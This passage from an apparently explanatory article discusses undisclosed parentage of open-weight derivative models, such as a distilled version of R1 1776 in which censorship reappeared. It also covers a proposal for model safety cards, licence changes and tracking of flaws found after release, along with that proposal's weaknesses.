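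They were particularly concerned about models whose origins aren't disclosed. If a developer doesn't say which models wrote its training data, users can't tell where the model's refusals come from. Perplexity, for example, describes its 70-billion-weight model as a Llama model distilled from R1 1776, while Rager and colleagues describe it as DeepSeek's distilled model with the censorship trained out. If Perplexity is right, it is hard to explain where the model got the Chinese Communist Party's line, because neither Llama nor the full R1 1776 had shown that kind of censorship. The model's card also opens with the same account of testing, word for word, as the card for the full-size version.

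A safety card would list the parent models and any models whose outputs were used in training. It would record whether the maker had compared the altered model's safety with its parent's, list known failures and give a contact for reporting new ones. It would also state that its claims apply only to that release. Makers of derivatives would have to update or replace the card, repeat the safety tests after significant changes and document the changes. If whoever quantized R1 1776 had followed these rules and asked the right questions, they could have discovered that the censorship had returned.

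The proposal has several weaknesses, most of which Chae and colleagues acknowledge. Developers would fill in the cards themselves and could leave out embarrassing results. A long form can also make a model look safer without making it so. Outside audits would help, but auditors already skip most derivatives. Hosting sites could remove models whose makers ignore the rules, but this would not affect copies already downloaded or posted elsewhere.

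Cards also get lost when people copy and repost models. Chae and colleagues want to rewrite the Apache licence, the most widely used for open-weight models, so that the model card replaces its copyright notice. Redistributors must already pass on the notice, so under the new licence they would presumably have to pass on the card. But courts may decide that copyright doesn't protect weights, which would weaken any licence based on copyright.

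The biggest gap is in handling flaws found after release. A developer can add a new flaw to the model's card, but someone who downloaded the model last year has no reason to reread it. Chae and colleagues left automatic tracking for future work, suggesting digitally signed, machine-readable cards and hosting sites that pass information from parent models to their derivatives. Hugging Face could start by using its existing family trees to show R1's known flaws on the pages of all 285 declared fine-tuned versions until their makers post a new test. That would miss private copies and any derivative whose maker never named R1 as its parent.
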